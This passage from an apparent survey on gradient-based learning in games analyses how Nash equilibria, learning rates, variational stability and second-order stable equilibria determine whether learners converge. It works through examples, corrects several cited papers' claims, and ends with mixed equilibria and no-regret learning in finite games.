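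A Nash equilibrium of a potential game may still be a saddle of the potential. In Chasnov and colleagues' example, player 1 chooses x₁ and x₂, player 2 chooses y₁ and y₂, and the losses are

f₁ = x₁² + 2x₂² + p(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) and f₂ = 3y₁² + 4y₂² + p(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂).

Player 1's own Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 4, and player 2's has 6 and 8, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium for every p. The block of the Jacobian J for x₁ and y₁ is [[2, p], [p, 6]], whose smaller eigenvalue is 4 − √(p² + 4). This is negative when |p| > 2√3 (about 3.46), and gradient learners then almost never reach the origin. Chasnov and colleagues also prove general bounds on how far an interaction of a given strength can move the smallest and largest eigenvalues of J beyond those of the players' own Hessians, and these bounds are exact in this example.

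They are wrong, however, about learning rates in potential games. They write that Nash equilibria of these games are in general not robust to changes in the rates, and give a sufficient condition for robustness. No condition is needed, because the potential φ still falls along the flow when each player learns at its own rate. It falls at the rate ξᵀΓξ, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of learning rates. Strict minima of φ are therefore attracting and saddles are not, whatever the learning rates, although each player's step must still be small enough.

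The sufficient condition also contains a slip, because under the paper's sign convention it compares the interaction strength with the largest eigenvalues of the players' own Hessians. In the example, this gives p² < 4 × 8 = 32, so at p = 5 the condition would certify as stable an equilibrium that is a saddle. The correct condition uses the smallest eigenvalues, which gives p² < 2 × 6 = 12.

### When the interaction is neither

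For games that are neither zero-sum nor potential, Chasnov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a point to be unstable. It compares the outward push of S with the rotation of A. Split a displacement from the point into a part u along the eigenvectors of S with negative eigenvalues, where S pushes the players away, and a part v along the other eigenvectors. Let −s₁ be the negative eigenvalue closest to zero and s₂ the smallest of the others. The antisymmetric part A turns some of u into v and back. Let k be the largest factor by which it does so. Then J has an eigenvalue with negative real part if

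k < (s₁ + s₂)/2 < s₁.

To see why, follow E = |u|² − |v|² along the linearised flow. Half its rate of change is at least

s₁|u|² + s₂|v|² − 2k|u||v|.

Let σ = (s₁ − s₂)/2, which is positive by the second inequality. Subtracting σE from this expression leaves ½(s₁ + s₂)(|u|² + |v|²) − 2k|u||v|, which is positive by the first inequality. So E grows at least as fast as e^(2σt), and players who start with |u| > |v| never return to the point. Rotation can counteract the outward push only by turning u into v quickly enough for the inward pull to act on it.

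Chasnov and colleagues apply the condition to the losses

f₁ = −x₁² + 3x₂² − x₁x₂ + 8x₁y₁ − 2x₂y₂ and
f₂ = y₁² + 4y₂² − y₁y₂ + 2x₁y₂ + 2x₂y₁.

At the origin, S has eigenvalues −4.8, 4.4, 5.7 and 8.7, and k is 4.0. Since 4.0 < 4.6 < 4.8, the origin is unstable. J indeed has an eigenvalue of about −2.65.

The condition doesn't cover some simpler games. In the game with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2, S has eigenvalues 3 and −1 and there is no rotation, but (1 + 3)/2 is more than 1, so the second inequality fails. Setting σ = 0 in the same argument gives another sufficient condition, k² < s₁s₂, which covers this game.

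### Learning rates that decide stability

The promise that an attracting Nash equilibrium survives any change of learning rates holds for two players with one number each, in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games. It fails with three players. Let

J = [[1, 2, 3], [2, 1, 0], [−3, 0, 1]],

where each player controls one number. The own curvatures are all 1, so the point is a Nash equilibrium, and the eigenvalues are 1 and 1 ± i√5, so it attracts gradient play at equal rates. Now let player 3 learn at τ times the rate of the others, which multiplies the last row by τ. The eigenvalues λ solve

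λ³ − Tλ² + Qλ − D = 0,

where T = 2 + τ is the trace, Q = 11τ − 3 is the sum of the three two-by-two determinants on the diagonal, and D = 6τ is the determinant.

By the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard criterion from control theory, all three eigenvalues have positive real part exactly when T > 0, D > 0 and TQ > D. The last inequality marks the point where a complex pair reaches the imaginary axis. If the eigenvalues are iω, −iω and r, then T = r, Q = ω² and D = rω², so TQ = D. Here TQ > D becomes

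11τ² + 13τ − 6 > 0,

which holds when τ is above about 0.355. At τ = 0.2 the eigenvalues are about 2.67 and −0.23 ± 0.63i, and the players spiral away.

Players 1 and 2 play the game with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2, and without player 3 they would move away from the equilibrium. Player 3 keeps them there by reacting to player 1 and pushing it back, but below τ = 0.355 it reacts too late. The equilibrium also becomes unstable if player 2 learns more than √10 (about 3.16) times as fast as the others. Player 1 can learn at any speed without destabilising it.

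In 2019 Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, had published another three-player case, with

J = [[2, 9, 0], [0, 2, 6], [9, 0, 12]].

The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 14.9 and 0.5 ± 6.0i. When player 3 learns five times slower, they become 6.7 and −0.2 ± 4.0i, and the equilibrium becomes unstable. No pair of players is unstable on its own. The instability comes from the loop in which player 1 reacts to player 2, player 2 to player 3 and player 3 to player 1. If τ is player 3's learning rate relative to the others', the Routh–Hurwitz test requires 576τ² − 294τ + 16 > 0 for stability, which fails only for τ between about 0.06 and 0.45. Below that range, the equilibrium attracts again because the other two players have time to settle before player 3 moves.

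In a two-player game, the players' relative learning rates can determine whether gradient play converges to a Nash equilibrium if at least one player controls more than one number. Suppose player 1 controls the first two numbers in the earlier example, with matrix [[1, 0, 3], [0, 4, 10], [−2, 2, 1]], and player 2 controls the third. The Nash equilibrium is a strict saddle when both players learn at the same rate, but it attracts gradient play if player 2's rate is less than about 0.38 times player 1's.

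### Which equilibrium the players reach

Even when learning rates can't change which equilibria attract, they can change where the players end up. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* demonstrates this with a location game in which each player picks an angle, wants to be near a favourite angle and wants to be far from the other player. The losses are

f₁ = −cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ − θ₂) and f₂ = −1.5 cos(θ₂ − π/8) + cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

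The players share the interaction term, so this is a potential game. It has two attracting Nash equilibria, (−1.063, 1.014) and (1.408, −0.325), and both attract at any learning rates.

The paper compares a fast learning rate of 0.171 with a slow one of 0.017. From the starting points (π/3, π/3) and (−π/3, −π/3), players with equal rates reach the equilibrium at (−1.063, 1.014), whether both are fast or both are slow. With unequal rates, the outcome can change. From (π/3, π/3), a fast player 2 quickly moves to its best reply to player 1's current angle, about −0.3, while player 1 moves slowly from π/3 and ends near 1.408.

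In these runs, the faster player tends to reach the bottom of its own loss first and then follow the slower player, much as a follower responds to a leader in a Stackelberg game. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues suggest that it is therefore usually better to be the slower learner. The location game gives two exceptions. Both players have lower losses at (−1.063, 1.014) than at the other equilibrium (−0.97 versus −0.32 for player 1, and −1.70 versus −1.29 for player 2). Player 1 does worse as the slower learner than it would with equal rates when the game starts at (π/3, π/3), and so does player 2 when it starts at (−π/3, −π/3).

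In another experiment, four particles cross a circle while trying to avoid each other and use little fuel. Each particle first computes its best route ignoring the others, and then all of them adjust their routes by gradient steps. The routes they settle on depend on which particle learns more slowly, so a particle could use its learning rate to stay closer to its original route.

### The limit of very unequal rates

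The 2019 papers also examine learning with noisy gradients when one player's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the other's. In the simulations, the step sizes at round k are 1/(1 + k) for the fast player and 1/(1 + k log(k + 1)) for the slow one, so the ratio of slow to fast tends to zero. Suppose that for every fixed choice x₂ of the slow player, the fast player's gradient flow converges to a single point r(x₂). Then the fast player eventually stays close to r(x₂), and the slow player follows its own gradient evaluated at (r(x₂), x₂). If that reduced flow has one global attractor and the choices stay bounded, the players converge to the corresponding joint choice with probability one.

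The limit may be a non-Nash attractor, as in the game with a = 2, d = −1, b = 2 and c = −2 when player 1 is the fast player. In zero-sum games, a finite ratio is enough to produce the limiting behaviour. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez, 2020) shows that each strict (nondegenerate) local minimax point attracts at every ratio above some finite value, and that every other zero of ξ becomes unstable.

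### How fast the players get there

Chasnov and colleagues report that unequal step sizes can also speed up convergence when rotation dominates. In a zero-sum game where each player controls two numbers, they fix player 1's step size at 0.001 and vary player 2's. With weak curvature and strong interaction, convergence is fastest when player 2's step size is about 28 times player 1's.

Much of this gain comes from longer steps, whatever their ratio. The eigenvalue bounds for zero-sum games show that if both players used a step of 0.028, the distance would eventually shrink by at least 0.77% per round. With steps of 0.001 and 0.028, it shrinks by at most 0.64%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that unequal rates beat equal rates when both are well chosen.

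Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues also bound the number of rounds learners need to get close to an equilibrium. For equal rates, let s be the smallest eigenvalue of S and L the largest factor by which J stretches a vector, both taken over a ball of radius r around the equilibrium. With step size s/L², each round multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − s²/L², so players who start in the ball are within ε of the equilibrium after about 2(L²/s²) log(r/ε) rounds. They state the theorem for attracting differential Nash equilibria, but the proof needs S to be positive definite throughout the ball, which with equal rates means the equilibrium must be SOS.

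The guaranteed speed can be very low. In a linear-quadratic game with three players and a four-dimensional state, s² is 19.4 and L² is 290,000, so the step size is 0.000015 and the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in distance only about every 69,000 rounds. With this step size, policy gradient converged to the Nash equilibrium at least as fast as the bound guarantees, and it converged faster with larger steps.

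## 2022: second-order stable equilibria, their convergence theorem and its limits

The speed bound that Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues proved in 2019 holds only where S is positive definite. A separate line of research started from a similar condition to study which equilibria attract learners with noisy gradient estimates.

### Variational stability

Rosen's condition compares every joint choice with every other, but the proof that the gradient flow converges under it uses only comparisons with the equilibrium x\*. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, kept just those comparisons. In terms of losses, they define x\* as variationally stable if

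ξ(x)ᵀ(x − x\*) > 0 for every x ≠ x\* in some neighbourhood of x\*.

The joint gradient step points along −ξ(x), so from every nearby x it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction to the equilibrium. If the inequality holds for every x in the game, x\* is globally variationally stable. The name is a reference to evolutionary stability, a concept from biology that describes a population whose behaviour resists invasion by rare mutants.

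The definition covers games that Rosen's condition excludes. In one of Mertikopoulos and Zhou's examples, a single player chooses d numbers between 0 and 1 to minimise the loss √(1 + x₁) + … + √(1 + x_d). This loss curves downwards everywhere, so it isn't convex. But it increases with each number, so ξ(x)ᵀx is positive everywhere except at the origin. The origin is therefore globally variationally stable.

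The players in the model see only noisy estimates of their own gradients, with zero-mean errors of bounded variance. Each player keeps a running total of its gradient steps and, in the simplest version, plays the point of its choice set closest to that total. If the steps shrink suitably, the players converge to a globally variationally stable equilibrium with probability one. If the equilibrium is only locally stable, they converge to it with high probability when they start close enough.

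Variational stability sets no minimum strength for the pull toward the equilibrium. In the earlier game with losses x⁴ + xy and y⁴ − xy, the inner product ξ(x)ᵀ(x − x\*) is 4x⁴ + 4y⁴ at the point (x, y). The origin is therefore globally variationally stable, but the pull near it is so weak that the distance to it falls only as 1/√t.

### The SOS condition

An SOS equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium at which the pull is at least proportional to the squared distance. That is, there is a constant μ > 0 such that

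ξ(x)ᵀ(x − x\*) ≥ μ|x − x\*|² for every x in some neighbourhood of x\*.

At an interior point, this is the same as requiring S to be positive definite at x\*. Write δ = x − x\*. Since ξ(x\*) = 0, ξ(x) equals Jδ plus terms much smaller than |δ|, and therefore

ξ(x)ᵀδ = δᵀSδ + (terms much smaller than |δ|²).

If the smallest eigenvalue of S is positive, the SOS inequality holds close to x\* for any μ below that eigenvalue. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds for some μ. Setting δ = εu for any unit vector u, dividing by ε² and letting ε shrink to zero gives uᵀSu ≥ μ, so every eigenvalue of S is at least μ.

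The matrix condition was in use before it got its current name. Mertikopoulos and Zhou used it as a test for variational stability, and *Second-Order Mirror Descent* (2021) describes it as the more common test because the inequality that defines variational stability is hard to verify directly. *On the convergence of single-call stochastic extra-gradient methods* (2019) calls a point that meets the condition a "regular solution" and proves that some methods related to gradient play converge to it at a geometric rate. In 2022, Giannou and colleagues applied the condition to policies in reinforcement learning and called those that meet it second-order stationary. *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) uses the same label for games with continuous choices.

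Giannou and colleagues put the matrix condition into the definition itself. In terms of losses, they require δᵀJδ > 0 for every displacement δ that the players can make from x\*, and they derive the SOS inequality from that. On the boundary of the players' choice sets, the two versions differ. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and both receive the payoff xy, so that each has the loss −xy. At (1, 1) either player would lose by lowering its number, so this is a strict equilibrium. If the players lower their numbers by p and q, then δᵀJδ = −2pq, which has the wrong sign. But

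ξ(x)ᵀδ = p + q − 2pq,

and this is at least p² + q² whenever p + q ≤ 1. The inequality holds with μ = 1, so (1, 1) is SOS by the inequality and not by the matrix condition. The players' own gradients don't vanish at this corner, and their pull is stronger than the effect of the curvature.

Giannou and colleagues count all strict equilibria as SOS. All strict equilibria do satisfy the inequality, but this game shows that some don't satisfy the paper's own definition. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using the inequality as the definition of SOS.

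### From SOS to Nash

Every SOS equilibrium is variationally stable, because μ|x − x\*|² is positive whenever x differs from x\*.

Every variationally stable point is in turn a strict local Nash equilibrium, even if the losses aren't convex. Let player i move from x_i\* to x_i\* + τz for some direction z and small τ > 0, while the others stay put. Only player i's part of the displacement is nonzero, so

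d/dτ f_i = ∇ᵢfᵢ(x)ᵀz = ξ(x)ᵀ(x − x\*)/τ > 0.

Player i's loss therefore rises all along the way. If the inequality holds globally, no player can gain by any move, however large.

A variationally stable point x\* is also isolated from other Nash equilibria. At any other Nash equilibrium x′, no player can lower its loss by moving slightly towards x\*, so ξ(x′)ᵀ(x\* − x′) ≥ 0. This product is negative throughout the neighbourhood where x\* is variationally stable, except at x\* itself, so x′ must lie outside that neighbourhood.

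Neither implication can be reversed. In the game with losses x⁴ + xy and y⁴ − xy, the origin is variationally stable but not SOS, because S is zero there. In the game with losses xy and −xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium but not variationally stable, because ξ(x)ᵀ(x − x\*) is zero everywhere.

### How far the pull reaches

The SOS inequality also gives a distance within which the equilibrium is sure to attract. Let μ now be the smallest eigenvalue of S at an interior SOS equilibrium, and suppose J changes by at most L times the distance from x\*. Along the line from x\* to x,

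ξ(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x\* + τδ)δ dτ.

At the point x\* + τδ, the number δᵀJδ is at least μ|δ|² − τL|δ|³. Integrating over τ gives

ξ(x)ᵀδ ≥ (μ − L|δ|/2)|δ|².

The right side is positive as long as |δ| < 2μ/L. Players who start within that radius and follow the gradient flow keep getting closer to x\*, so they stay within it and converge to x\*. Within μ/L, the pull toward x\* keeps at least half its strength. Shcherbinin and colleagues use the more conservative radius μ/(2L).

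In general the radius 2μ/L can't be improved. For a single player with the loss x²/2 − x³/3, the slope is x − x² and the curvature is 1 − 2x. At the minimum x = 0, μ is 1 and L is 2, so the guaranteed radius is 1. The slope is also zero at x = 1, and if the player starts beyond that point, x grows without bound.

In other games the guaranteed radius is much smaller than the distance from which players can converge. In the location game with two attracting equilibria, J changes between any two points by at most 4.33 times the distance between them. The smallest eigenvalue of S is about 0.73 at (−1.063, 1.014) and 0.30 at (1.408, −0.325), so the guaranteed radii are about 0.34 and 0.14. Players with equal learning rates reach the first equilibrium from (π/3, π/3), which is 2.1 away.

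### Noisy learners near an SOS equilibrium

Giannou and colleagues proved their convergence theorem for stochastic games, in which the players move between finitely many states. In each state every player picks an action, and the actions determine the payoffs, the probabilities of the next state and the probability that the game ends. A player's policy gives their action probabilities in every state. The players keep their policies fixed during each run of the game, called an episode, and take a gradient step after it. The proof relies mainly on the SOS inequality and bounded gradients, so it also works for other differentiable games.

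In round t the players move to

x(t+1) = Π(x(t) − g_t(ξ(x(t)) + w_t)),

where Π maps a point to the nearest one the players may choose and w_t is an error with mean zero and bounded variance. The step sizes are g_t = γ/(t + m)^p with p above ½ and at most 1, so their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

Let D_t be half the squared distance |δ_t|² from x(t) to x\*. Applying Π can't take the players further from x\*, which is itself an allowed point, so

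D_{t+1} ≤ D_t − g_t ξ(x(t))ᵀδ_t − g_t w_tᵀδ_t + ½g_t²|ξ(x(t)) + w_t|².

By the SOS inequality, ξ(x(t))ᵀδ_t is at least μ|δ_t|² = 2μD_t. So

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2μg_t)D_t + (an error with mean zero) + (a term of order g_t²).

The inequality holds only in some ball B around x\*, so the proof must first show that the players are likely to stay in B. While they are in B, the pull can only lower D, so after t rounds D exceeds its starting value by at most M_t + R_t, where M_t is the sum of the mean-zero errors and R_t is the sum of the terms of order g_t². If the players start close to x\*, they can leave B only if M_t + R_t becomes large.

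The errors in different rounds are uncorrelated, so the expected value of M_t² is the sum of the expected squares, which is at most a constant times Σg_t². The expected value of R_t has a similar bound. Giannou and colleagues add up, over all rounds, the probability that M_t² + R_t first crosses a fixed threshold in that round. The total is at most a constant times Σg_t², which is finite and shrinks as γ gets smaller or m gets larger. For any ε > 0, the players therefore stay in B forever with probability at least 1 − ε if their steps are small enough.

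If the players stay near x\*, they converge to it with probability one. If they always kept some minimum distance from x\*, the pull would lower D by at least a fixed multiple of g_t in each round. Since the g_t have an infinite sum and the errors a finite one, D would eventually become negative, which is impossible. The players must therefore come arbitrarily close to x\*. A further argument shows that D converges, so its limit must be zero.

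Up to this point, the proof needs only variational stability. The SOS inequality adds the speed.

### Rates of convergence

The players' convergence rate depends on what they know about their gradients. If they know their gradients exactly, they can use a fixed step size g. Near an interior SOS equilibrium, the bound for strongly monotone games then applies, so their distance to the equilibrium falls geometrically if g is small enough.

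With unbiased noise, a fixed step would leave the players jittering around the equilibrium, so the steps have to shrink. Taking the average of the recursion removes the mean-zero error:

E[D_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − 2μg_t)E[D_t] + Cg_t².

Here C is a constant, and the averages count only runs in which the players are still in B. Let g_t = γ/t and try a solution of the form c/t. From one round to the next, c/t falls by about c/t². The right side falls by (2μγc − Cγ²)/t². The two match when

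c = Cγ²/(2μγ − 1),

which is positive only if 2μγ > 1. So the squared distance falls as 1/t if γ is large enough. Giannou and colleagues point out that no method can improve on this rate in general, even if the inequality holds everywhere, because the same limit applies to minimising a single convex function from noisy gradients.

If 2μγ is below 1, the squared distance is only guaranteed to fall as t^(−2μγ). With μ = 0.1 and γ = 1, for example, reducing this bound tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds. Players who don't know μ can't tell in advance whether their γ is large enough.

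In the last of the three cases, each player sees only its own payoffs and has to estimate its gradient from them. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the gradient by multiplying the player's total payoff in an episode by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions it took. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance can grow in inverse proportion to the smallest probability the player gives to any action, so it can become unbounded near a pure strategy. To prevent this, each player picks a random action with a small probability e_t. This keeps the variance below a multiple of 1/e_t but introduces a systematic error of order e_t.

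With g_t = γ/t, the systematic error adds a term of order e_t/t to the recursion, and the noise adds one of order 1/(t²e_t). When e_t is proportional to 1/√t, both terms are of order t^(−3/2), and any other power of t would make one of them shrink more slowly. Trying c/√t as a solution, as before, shows that the squared distance falls as 1/√t, provided that 2μγ > ½. The distance then falls as t^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for unbiased gradients of bounded variance.

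Giannou and colleagues suggest using a constant step size for much of the training, which helps the players get near an equilibrium, and then shrinking the steps as 1/t so that the players can settle there.

### Which policies are SOS

In the stochastic games that Giannou and colleagues study, only strict policies satisfy the SOS condition. They remark that it isn't easy to construct an SOS policy that isn't strict, but that they know of no argument that rules one out. Such policies can be ruled out with a short argument that uses their assumption that the players reach every state with positive probability.

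At a variationally stable point, a player's loss strictly rises when it moves alone, so its policy can't mix actions. With the other players' policies fixed, player i faces a single-player decision problem. If its equilibrium policy mixed two actions in some state, both would have to be optimal there, and player i could shift probability from one to the other without changing its loss. For the same reason, no other action can be as good as the one it uses, so the policy is strict.

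Conversely, at a strict policy the pull is at least a constant times the distance, which for small distances is more than a constant times the squared distance. In these games, the SOS, variationally stable and strict policies are therefore the same. For the single-state case, *Survival of the strictest* (2021) also proves that the variationally stable points of a finite game are exactly its strict equilibria. Players can reach such equilibria in finitely many rounds if they change how they project back onto their choice sets.

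The theorem therefore doesn't cover any mixed policies in these games. Interior SOS equilibria are common in games with continuous choices, such as those where firms choose how much to produce.

### Why the guarantee is local

The theorem covers only players who start close to the equilibrium, and even then it allows a probability ε of failure.

Starting near the equilibrium matters because a game can have several equilibria, and gradient learners can also end up in a cycle. If another equilibrium also attracts learners, no rule of this kind can converge to a given SOS equilibrium from every starting point. Guaranteeing convergence from every starting point requires a global property, such as an inequality that holds for all x.

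The probability of failure comes from noise in the gradient estimates. In the earlier example, the player's loss is x²/2 − x³/3, and its minimum at 0 attracts every point below 1. At x = 0.9 the true gradient is 0.09. With a step size of 0.1, a single estimate that is too low by 3 moves the player to 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.91 = 1.19. From there, even exact gradient descent moves the player further from the minimum. Smaller steps make such an escape less likely, but a long enough run of bad estimates can still cause it if the errors can be larger than the true gradient.

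Shcherbinin and colleagues overlook this when they cite the theorem. They write that policy gradient converges with probability one from any start inside the ball where the inequality holds, if the step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The theorem guarantees convergence only with probability 1 − ε, for players who start in a smaller ball and take small enough steps. A later result in the same paper gives convergence with probability one, but it assumes that the players stay in the region.

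### Attracting equilibria that are not SOS

The game with a = d = 1, b = 4 and c = 0 has an equilibrium that attracts gradient play without being SOS. The same happens if player 2 responds weakly to player 1, as in

J = [[1, 4], [0.2, 1]].

Both own curvatures are 1, so the origin is a differential Nash equilibrium. The eigenvalues of J are 1.89 and 0.11, so the origin attracts gradient play. But S = [[1, 2.1], [2.1, 1]] has eigenvalues 3.1 and −1.1, so S is not positive definite.

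This contradicts a 2020 claim by Mazumdar and colleagues that variationally stable equilibria and attracting differential Nash equilibria are the same whenever the losses are twice continuously differentiable. At (1, −1) in this game, ξ is (−3, −0.8), and ξ(x)ᵀ(x − x\*) is −2.2. The product is also negative at every other point on the line through (1, −1) and the origin, except the origin itself. Some of these points are arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin isn't variationally stable. The claim also fails in the other direction. In the game with losses x⁴ + xy and y⁴ − xy, the origin is variationally stable, but it isn't a differential Nash equilibrium because the own Hessians vanish there. The eigenvalues of J at the origin are also purely imaginary.

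Weights like Rosen's work for J = [[1, 4], [0.2, 1]]. With weights 1 and 20, RJ = [[1, 4], [4, 20]], which is symmetric and positive definite, so x² + 20y² decreases along the flow. Weighting player 2 by 20 has the same effect on S as multiplying its loss by 20. This rescaling makes a non-SOS equilibrium SOS without changing either player's preferences.

The same thing happens in a standard economic model. In a Cournot market with N firms, firm i produces x_i, the price is a − Σb_jx_j, and each firm has a constant cost per unit. The diagonal entries of J are 2b_i, and the entry in row i and column j is b_j. If all the b_i are equal, S is positive definite. In general, S is positive definite exactly when

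(Σb_i)(Σ1/b_i) < (N + 2)².

This follows because dividing row i and column i of S by √b_i for each i gives the identity plus a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is ½(N − √((Σb_i)(Σ1/b_i))).

Mertikopoulos and Zhou simulated markets of 2 to 100 firms, drawing the b_i at random between 0 and 1, and report that S was positive definite in 65% to 75% of cases. These figures don't match the formula. With two firms, S is positive definite only if neither coefficient is more than about 13.9 times the other, which has a probability of 93%. With a hundred firms, the formula's left side is typically about three times its right side, so S is almost never positive definite.

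If the equilibrium is interior, it still attracts gradient play for any positive b_i. With b_i as firm i's weight, RJ has diagonal entries 2b_i² and off-diagonal entries b_ib_j. This matrix is symmetric and positive definite, so Σb_i(x_i − x_i\*)² decreases along the flow.

Weights can't repair every attracting equilibrium. One example is the three-player game in which player 3's learning rate decides stability, with

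J = [[1, 2, 3], [2, 1, 0], [−3, 0, 1]].

Rosen's condition fails there because players 1 and 2 would drift away on their own. A more general measure of distance still works. By a theorem of Lyapunov, a point is attracting exactly when there is a positive definite matrix P, possibly one that mixes different players' choices, such that PJ + (PJ)ᵀ is positive definite. Then δᵀPδ falls along the linearised flow. In this game,

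12x² + 15y² + 18z² − 12xy − 10xz + 28yz

is such a measure, and it falls at the rate 30x² + 6y² + 6z². An interior equilibrium is SOS if the identity matrix works as P, and it passes Rosen's test locally if some P with only the players' weights on its diagonal does.

The proof of the convergence theorem also works at an interior equilibrium if δᵀPδ replaces the squared distance. Noisy gradient learners that start near an attracting interior equilibrium therefore converge to it with probability 1 − ε, and at the rate 1/t if γ is large enough. Neither result requires SOS. With SOS, however, the proof can use ordinary distance, with no need to find P, and it covers equilibria on the boundary. An interior SOS equilibrium also remains attracting when the players change how they learn.

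### Metrics that destabilise an equilibrium

Suppose the players multiply the joint gradient by a symmetric positive definite matrix Q before they step, so that x′ = −Qξ(x). The metric is M = Q⁻¹. Since Qξ is zero only where ξ is, changing the metric doesn't move any equilibrium, but it can change which ones attract. In October 2026 Mahesh and colleagues adapted classical results on matrices to show that some metric makes an attracting point unstable exactly when S is indefinite there, meaning that S has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

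The first half of the proof shows that no metric can destabilise the point if S has no negative eigenvalue. Near the point the flow is δ′ = −M⁻¹Jδ. Measure the distance with the metric itself:

d/dt (½δᵀMδ) = −δᵀMM⁻¹Jδ = −δᵀJδ = −δᵀSδ.

The metric cancels, so if S is positive definite, this distance falls and the point is attracting under every metric M. If S has a zero eigenvalue but no negative one, the distance never grows, so no eigenvalue of M⁻¹J can have negative real part.

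For the other half, suppose S has a negative eigenvalue, and let v be a vector of length 1 with vᵀSv < 0. Set Q = I + t vvᵀ for some t > 0. The trace of QJ is then

tr J + t vᵀJv = tr J + t vᵀSv,

which is negative once t is large enough. The trace is the sum of the real parts of the eigenvalues, so at least one of them is negative and the point is unstable. An attracting point always has tr J > 0, so S always has a positive eigenvalue there, and a negative one makes it indefinite.

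For J = [[1, 4], [0.2, 1]], take v = (1, −1)/√2, for which vᵀSv = −1.1. The trace is 2 − 1.1t, which is negative when t is above 1.82. With t = 2,

Q = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] and QJ = [[1.8, 7], [−0.6, −2]].

The trace is −0.2 and the determinant is 0.6, so the eigenvalues are −0.1 ± 0.77i. The players now spiral away from an equilibrium that attracts them under plain gradient play. The real parts of both eigenvalues had to change sign, because det(QJ) = det(Q) det(J) and det(Q) > 0. For the same reason, no metric can make a two-variable strict saddle attract.

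In a two-player zero-sum game the interaction cancels in S, so every differential Nash equilibrium attracts under every metric.

Independent learners, who know only their own losses, can't use the metric in this example. Under Q, player 1 moves along −(2ξ₁ − ξ₂), so it needs ξ₂, the slope of player 2's loss in player 2's own variable. Player 2 likewise needs ξ₁. The rule therefore isn't uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense.

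Each player alone can only rescale or rotate its own gradient, so Q has no entries that link different players. When two players control one number each, such a Q is just a pair of step sizes, which can't change whether a differential Nash equilibrium attracts. So the equilibrium with J = [[1, 4], [0.2, 1]] attracts independent learners at any learning rates, although it isn't SOS. With three players, step sizes can change whether the equilibrium attracts, as in the game where stability depends on player 3's learning rate and S has eigenvalues 3, 1 and −1. If S is positive definite at an equilibrium, no choice of learning rates can make it unstable, as long as the steps are small.

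Someone who controls every player's updates, such as an engineer who trains all the networks or a planner who computes an equilibrium for several vehicles, can use a metric that mixes the players' gradients. Mahesh and colleagues use such a metric to make learners leave an equilibrium that the designer doesn't want.

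## 2020 to 2025: pure and mixed equilibria of finite games

At an interior SOS equilibrium, each player's own loss curves upwards, which helps keep the players there. In finite games, players choose probabilities over a fixed list of actions, and their losses have no such curvature. Whether learning reaches an equilibrium in these games depends mainly on whether it is pure or mixed.

### The zero-trace argument

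Each player's expected loss is linear in its own probabilities, so its Hessian with respect to those probabilities is zero, and the trace of J is zero too. The eigenvalues of J therefore sum to zero and can't all have positive real part, so gradient play is never attracted to a fully mixed equilibrium, in which every player uses all its actions. The same is true when players have different learning rates, because rescaling the rows of J leaves the zeros on its diagonal.

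In the remaining cases, either some eigenvalue has negative real part, which makes the equilibrium a strict saddle, or all eigenvalues lie on the imaginary axis.

Matching pennies, where the flow circles (½, ½), is an example of the second. If the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1,

J = [[0, −4], [4, 0]],

with eigenvalues ±4i.

A coordination game is an example of the first. If both players gain 1 when they pick the same action and 0 otherwise, J = [[0, −2], [−2, 0]], which has eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1, −1) and −2 in the direction (1, 1). With step size g = 0.1, players who start by playing their first actions with probabilities 0.51 and 0.50 both play them with certainty after 26 steps.

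### Regularised learning

Much of the literature on learning in finite games goes beyond plain gradient play and studies no-regret rules. A player's regret is its total loss so far minus the total loss of its best single action in hindsight, and a no-regret rule drives the average regret per round to zero. The most widely used family is follow the regularised leader (FTRL). Each player gives every action a score equal to minus the total loss that the action would have caused so far. With scores y, the player uses the strategy x that maximises yᵀx − h(x), where h is a convex penalty that stops the player from committing too early. If h is half the squared length of x, the strategies follow the gradient flow as long as they stay in the interior. If h is the negative entropy Σ x_a log x_a, the rule is exponential weights, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential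 of its score.

When all players have no regret, the frequencies of their joint actions over time approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, where no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This is a weak guarantee, since some of these equilibria use only strictly dominated actions. It also doesn't describe what the players do in any given round.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, proved that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under continuous-time FTRL. This means that players who start near the equilibrium stay near it and converge to it. The proof extends the zero-trace argument from a single point to the whole space of scores:

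1. An action's score changes at a rate that depends only on the other players' strategies, and so only on their scores. The rate has zero derivative with respect to the player's own scores, so the flow has zero divergence. By Liouville's formula, it preserves the volume of any set of starting scores.
2. Only differences between a player's scores matter. In terms of these differences, a fully mixed strategy corresponds to a single point. If a fully mixed equilibrium were asymptotically stable, a small region around that point would shrink towards it and lose its volume, which is impossible.
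3. If players use only some of their actions at the equilibrium, the region around it has infinite volume in score space, so the second step doesn't apply directly. With an entropy penalty, players who give an action zero probability never take it up again. They then play a smaller game in which the equilibrium is fully mixed, and the second step applies there. With a squared-length penalty, players near the equilibrium drop the unused actions in finite time, which leads to the same smaller game.

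The third step assumes that every unused action is strictly worse than the ones in use, which is true at every equilibrium of almost all games.

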